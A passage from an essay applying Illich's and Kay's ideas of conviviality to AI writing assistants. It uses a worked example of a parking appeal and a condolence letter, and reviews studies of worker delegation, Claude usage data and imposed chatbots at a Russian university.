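| Do not pass the work on to other people | Inferred from Illich's condition about equal use | Measure the time that readers and reviewers spend on the output |

The requirement that an AI system leave people able to continue without it is the weakest inference. Kay never said that people should manage everything unaided. Illich called the telephone convivial, although callers can't talk across a city without one. The requirement makes sense only for abilities that a person already has or is trying to gain.

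The list leaves out Illich's condition that nobody should have to use a tool, because an employer or a school usually decides that and the designer cannot.

Companies have a reason to neglect some of these requirements. A service that earns more when people use it more gains from encouraging use, and one that makes leaving difficult keeps its customers. The technical work is easier. *Convivial Fabrication* gives seven design principles for craft software, and one of them, *modularity with shared data*, would help people edit parts of a system and take them elsewhere.

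### The same request for two letters

Suppose Ruth types "Write this letter" into an AI system twice in one week. On Monday she wants to contest a £70 parking fine. She had paid to park, but she typed the letter O instead of a zero in her registration number, so the machine's record doesn't match her car. On Thursday she wants to write to Daniel, a former colleague whose mother has died. Ruth met his mother twice and once borrowed her coat to walk home in the rain.

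An AI system could act as a ghostwriter and write the whole letter for Ruth. It could act as a critic and comment on her draft without rewriting it. Or it could supply materials, such as facts, questions and examples, for her to write from.

| Design | Parking appeal | Condolence letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriter | It asks for the date and the receipt, then writes 150 words. Ruth checks the facts and sends the letter after five minutes. | It writes four graceful sentences about a kind and generous woman, which would suit almost anybody's mother. |
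| Critic | Ruth spends 40 minutes on a draft about the warden's rudeness. The critic points out that she has not mentioned the receipt. | Ruth writes five clumsy sentences about the coat. The critic warns that "at least she had a long life" may hurt, and leaves the rest alone. |
| Supplier of materials | It gives her the deadline, the grounds for appeal and a list of the evidence she needs. She writes the letter in 15 minutes. | It asks what she remembers, and finds an old email in which Daniel described his mother's garden. Ruth writes about the garden and the coat. |

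The ghostwriter is the best choice for the parking appeal. Ruth wants her fine cancelled, and the letter is only a means to that end. The official who reads it needs the facts and does not care who arranged them. The other designs also produce a sound letter, but they take longer, and Ruth would want to spend the extra time only if she expected more fines or distrusted the draft.

Ruth's own writing matters in the condolence letter because Daniel will read it partly as a sign that she sat down and thought about his mother. A generated letter would mislead him about that, and telling the ghostwriter about the coat would make the letter more personal but no less misleading. The critic suits Ruth if she already has something to say, and the supplier of materials suits her if she doesn't know how to start. Both can turn into ghostwriting, because a critic that corrects every awkward phrase ends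 up rewriting the letter, and sample sentences can steer what she writes.

Ruth could ask whether she would mind the reader knowing how she produced the letter. The parking official would not care, but Daniel might. Honesty seems to matter more here than authorship, since the bereaved often treasure printed sympathy cards even though they know the sender didn't write the verse.

Since the two requests use the same words, the system has to go by their subject, which is only a guide. Some people enjoy fighting the council and may want to write to it themselves. A manager who has to write to the families of thirty former employees may want a draft, as may a close friend who is too upset to write. The system can settle the matter by asking Ruth whether she wants a draft or help with her own. By Horvitz's reasoning about interruptions, asking matters more for the condolence letter, because a wrong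 guess is harder to undo. Ruth can delete an unwanted draft, but after reading it she may struggle to find her own words.

### If the machine writes better

A current model probably writes better prose than Ruth in both cases. For the parking appeal, that is a good reason to use it. Daniel, however, would hardly be better off with a more elegant letter. People still play chess, although computers have long beaten the best players, because they value the playing itself.

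The objection is much stronger when other people depend on the result. If software alone finds more cancers than a doctor, the doctor's enjoyment of reading scans is no reason to keep reading them. Kay's rule applies to people's own pursuits and doesn't justify giving others a worse service.

Many professions lie in between. A translator of novels may love the work and also owe readers the best version available. If a model's translation were clearly better, the translator could still translate for pleasure or do the parts where a human reading added something. But it would be unfair to charge readers for a worse book without telling them. The requirements help the translator see what the system has taken over, but they do not preserve the job.

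### Asking without refusing

Another objection is that this approach is paternalistic. An adult who asks for a letter should get one, and a system that insisted on questions and hints would be replacing the user's idea of a good life with its designers'. The objection is right about refusing to write the letter, which would break Illich's own condition that people use a tool for a purpose they choose. Ruth is also acting autonomously, in Calvo and Peters's sense, if she gives up control willingly.

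The system should therefore ask what the user wants and then comply. It should give hints without answers only where someone has agreed to learn, as in a school or a course the user chose. Repeated questions would be a nuisance, so the system should remember that Ruth wants finished parking appeals, without assuming that she wants finished condolence letters. She should also be able to turn the questions off.

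No starting point is neutral, however. Always beginning with a complete draft pushes people towards accepting one, while beginning with questions pushes them towards writing. Designers have to choose a default, and the fair course is to let users see and change it. Some people will still regret sending a model's words, as some of Claude's users did. A system that refused to write letters would prevent that regret, but it would also deny a letter to everyone who would have been content with one.

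### When delegation is freedom

Delegation means something different to many disabled people. Someone with severe fatigue may have two good hours a day and not want to spend one of them dealing with the council. Someone who cannot use a keyboard may need an agent to fill in every form. The independent living movement has long defined independence as deciding for oneself, with whatever help that takes, so a rule that favours doing things unaided would be wrong for these users.

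The requirement to leave people able to continue alone needs the most revision. Some people depend on a system as others depend on a wheelchair, and that dependence is not a failure of the design. They need assurance that the help will not disappear, and being able to leave with their work matters more to them than being able to manage without a machine. The system should therefore come with a working substitute, keep their records in a form that other systems can read, and not change its behaviour suddenly.

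Not all disabled people want a system that writes for them. A man who has lost some of his speech after a stroke may want one that suggests words one at a time, so that he can write a condolence letter himself, even if it takes longer. *Convivial Fabrication* cites research that has used Illich's ideas to study music software for blind and visually impaired people, and assistive prototypes that can expand or limit what a disabled person can do.

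### Scoring a chatbot

Illich's seven conditions give a mixed verdict on a general chatbot at the end of 2026:

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody can easily use it | Met | People ask in ordinary language, though they need a device and a connection |
| As often or as seldom as they want | Partly met | They can stop at any time, but free versions limit use and replies often end with an offer to do more |
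| For a purpose they choose | Mostly met | It handles almost any subject, but the company decides which requests the model refuses |
| Without preventing equal use by others | Partly met | One conversation rarely blocks another, but other people have to read or check the output |
| Without a certificate | Met | Most services require only an account and a minimum age |
| Without obligation | Depends on the setting | It is optional at home and compulsory in some jobs and courses |
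| Expresses the user's meaning | Depends on the design | A critic leaves the user's words alone, while a ghostwriter replaces them |

Illich valued the telephone partly because officials could not decide what callers said, whereas chatbot companies train their models to refuse some requests. But if callers are planning a crime, a telephone only carries the plan, while a chatbot could improve it. Refusing to help with serious harm fits Illich's view that other people's equal liberty limits each person's own, but refusing to discuss a lawful subject because it might embarrass the company does not.

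Adding up the verdicts would be misleading, because Illich doesn't say how much ease of use makes up for a loss of expression. The verdicts on obligation and expression also depend on who introduces the chatbot and how, so the same model could pass in one place and fail in another.

### Imposed chatbots at a Russian university

Shipovalova and Filatova (2026), in *Convivial or Manipulative Tools?*, found such a difference at the School of Advanced Studies of the University of Tyumen. In 2024 the school ran ten experimental courses with "course personas", chatbots that drew on the literature for each course. The chatbots took over some of the teachers' functions, partly because the school had been short of English-speaking academics since 2022. The most radical courses had no subject specialist. A "mediator", often a senior student, organised the class, and the students questioned the chatbot.

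Shipovalova and Filatova interviewed 20 students. Many called the chatbot's answers empty or too general, and one said it was "like talking to a wall". Students rated the answers well below a teacher's even when the two were almost identical. Some sabotaged the tasks or quietly contacted teachers for an opinion. Students in one class grew closer because they disliked the chatbot, and they read the texts very carefully to have something to discuss without it.

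Outside class, nearly all of the same students used language models by choice and felt positive or neutral about it. The researchers conclude that a chatbot can be a convivial tool in a university if people adopt it voluntarily, its design and operation are transparent, the university does not reduce everything to efficiency, and the chatbot is part of real discussion among people. In the most successful activity, students built their own chatbots of historical figures and then wanted to improve them.

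The study supports Illich's condition about obligation, but less firmly than the contrast suggests. The chatbots replaced the students' professors, and one student complained of getting "some stupid machine" in place of a good teacher from Canada. The students may have been as angry about losing their teachers as about being made to use chatbots. The chatbots in class also differed from the ones students chose for themselves, and one of the researchers had helped to design the experiment. The study covered only twenty students at one unusual school, so its findings can't be generalized to Russian universities.

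Shipovalova and Filatova also use a stricter standard than Illich. They reserve the word "convivial" mainly for creative work with a chatbot, whereas most of the students' voluntary use was to save time on dull tasks. By Illich's conditions, using a chatbot for dull tasks is also convivial if the person chose to.

### Vetter's matrix and Voinea's criteria

Vetter's matrix covers much more than how a technology is used. According to P2P Foundation's *Matrix of Convivial Technology*, she drew it from research with German groups that develop open-source cargo bikes and composting toilets. It was meant for a "degrowth" society, one that deliberately produces and consumes less. *Technology assessment in 'imperialist ruins'?*, which Kastenhofer co-wrote with Vetter, gives the idea behind each of the matrix's five dimensions. Relatedness is about what a technology brings about between people. Accessibility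 is about who can build and use it, and how. Adaptability is about how independent it is and how well it fits with other things. Bio-interaction is about its effects on living organisms, and appropriateness is about how what goes in compares with what comes out, given the context.

Each dimension applies at four levels: materials, production, use and infrastructure. Bits & Bäume's *Matrix für konviviale Technik* sets out the resulting 20 fields as a blank form. A group fills in the fields with words and discusses them, without calculating a total.

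A chatbot would do fairly well in the five fields about use, since nearly anyone can use it and it adapts to many tasks, but much worse in the other 15. Only a few companies can build a leading model, and it depends on very large data centres. Kastenhofer and colleagues mention generative AI's energy and water use and the conditions of the low-paid "clickworkers" behind it. Quinton and Stefani add that AI is increasing energy demand, which was already growing despite big gains in efficiency.

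Illich's seven conditions would miss most of this, but his six threats would catch most of it. The matrix's weakness is that sympathetic groups designed it for judging their own projects. Two groups could fill in the same field quite differently, so the matrix is more useful for starting an argument about a chatbot than for settling one.

Voinea's list of criteria is shorter and closer to software. *Designing for conviviality* (Voinea, 2017) divides six criteria between the two sides of Illich's definition of conviviality. Flexibility, transparency and simplifiability serve the individual's freedom, while sharedness, creativity and stability serve the community. The published version has seven criteria and, according to *Taking conviviality seriously* (Quinton and Stefani, 2024), includes usability and sociality but not stability. Quinton and Stefani would add dependability, maintainability,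 accountability and compositionality (roughly, that parts combine well), and would rank all of these above performance.

For AI systems, stability should go back on the list, because a company can replace a model that people have learned to work with. The other criteria cover some of the seven requirements well. For example, flexibility covers editable parts, and transparency covers visible choices. But none of the criteria obviously covers prompting people to use a product more, which a flexible and transparent product could still do.

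### What workers want to hand over

The first requirement, finding out which part a person wants to do, is necessary because people want different things, as Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) show in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that the workers did themselves. For each task, workers thought about job security and whether they enjoyed the task, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do it for them completely.

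The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of tasks. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the share was only 17.1 per cent. One person in that group wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive but added "No content creation". Another used it for research and said "I create my design by myself". Both distinguished materials from work, as Kay does.

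People were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28. Squaring it shows how much of the variation in the ranking of tasks goes with enjoyment:

0.28 × 0.28 = about 0.08

Enjoyment accounts for about 8 per cent, so a system that guessed from the type of task, or even from how pleasant people generally find it, would often be wrong about a particular person, and asking them is more reliable.

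Shao and colleagues also asked how much collaboration each task needed, on a scale from none to essential. Workers preferred more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and editing was the only occupation in which most tasks got the highest level. These answers are weaker evidence of what workers want, because the question was how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", and some people may have been judging AI's ability. The experts' ratings also date from early 2025, and agents have become far more capable since then.

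Investment did not follow workers' wishes very closely. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks they might automate, and 41 per cent of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate.

### What people do with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude and separates augmentation, which includes learning, getting feedback and working on a task over several rounds, from automation, in which people hand the task over. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52 per cent of conversations on the Claude website as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. PPC Land, summarising Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), puts augmentation at 53 per cent in February 2026. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate much more. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of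 their use was automation.

These categories do not match Kay's. A conversation in which Ruth had a ghostwriter revise the condolence letter six times would probably count as augmentation, and one in which she had Claude sort her receipts in one step would count as automation, even though only the receipts, of the two, are materials.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates how many decisions users leave to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was higher in Claude Code, the company's agent for programming and other tasks, than in its chat products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. For blog posts, people made similar requests in both, but the median chat took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

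The average gap was 0.37 points, and it was still 0.26 when Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on the same model, Sonnet, so how much people delegate probably depends more on the product than on the model. People also choose which product to use, and someone who wants to hand over a blog post may open Claude Code for that reason. Still, a company that decides which product opens first partly decides how much of the work its users will do.

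Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, which is evidence against the idea that delegation makes people miserable. But the survey left out infrequent users, who may include people who cut back because they disliked the results of delegating. On average, respondents hoped that AI would take the drudgery and leave meaningful work to people.

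### Competitors who automate everything

A business that honours this hope may lose to one that does not, because people need time to take part. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they took up the tools, but even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. A competitor that removed the person would save most of that time.

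Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more than most companies do, so its figures are a poor guide to the average office. A company that followed the principle would still give up some speed, especially if it kept people involved at every step, which Kay's rule does not require. A design studio could automate its invoices, schedules and file conversions, leave the drawing to its designers, and still work much faster than before.

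That reply fails when customers will accept a generated drawing at a tenth of the price. Designers who keep drawing then lose those customers, however well their software meets the seven requirements. Illich expected individual restraint to fail in this way, so he wanted communities to agree on limits that bind everybody. A profession could do something similar on a smaller scale, for example by agreeing to label handmade work, but this would help only if enough buyers cared how the work was made.

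AI tools may also harm people who never get to use them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic itself was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. Junior staff have traditionally learned a profession by doing its simpler tasks, which are also the easiest to automate. A system that preserves its users' skills does not help people who are not hired in the first place.
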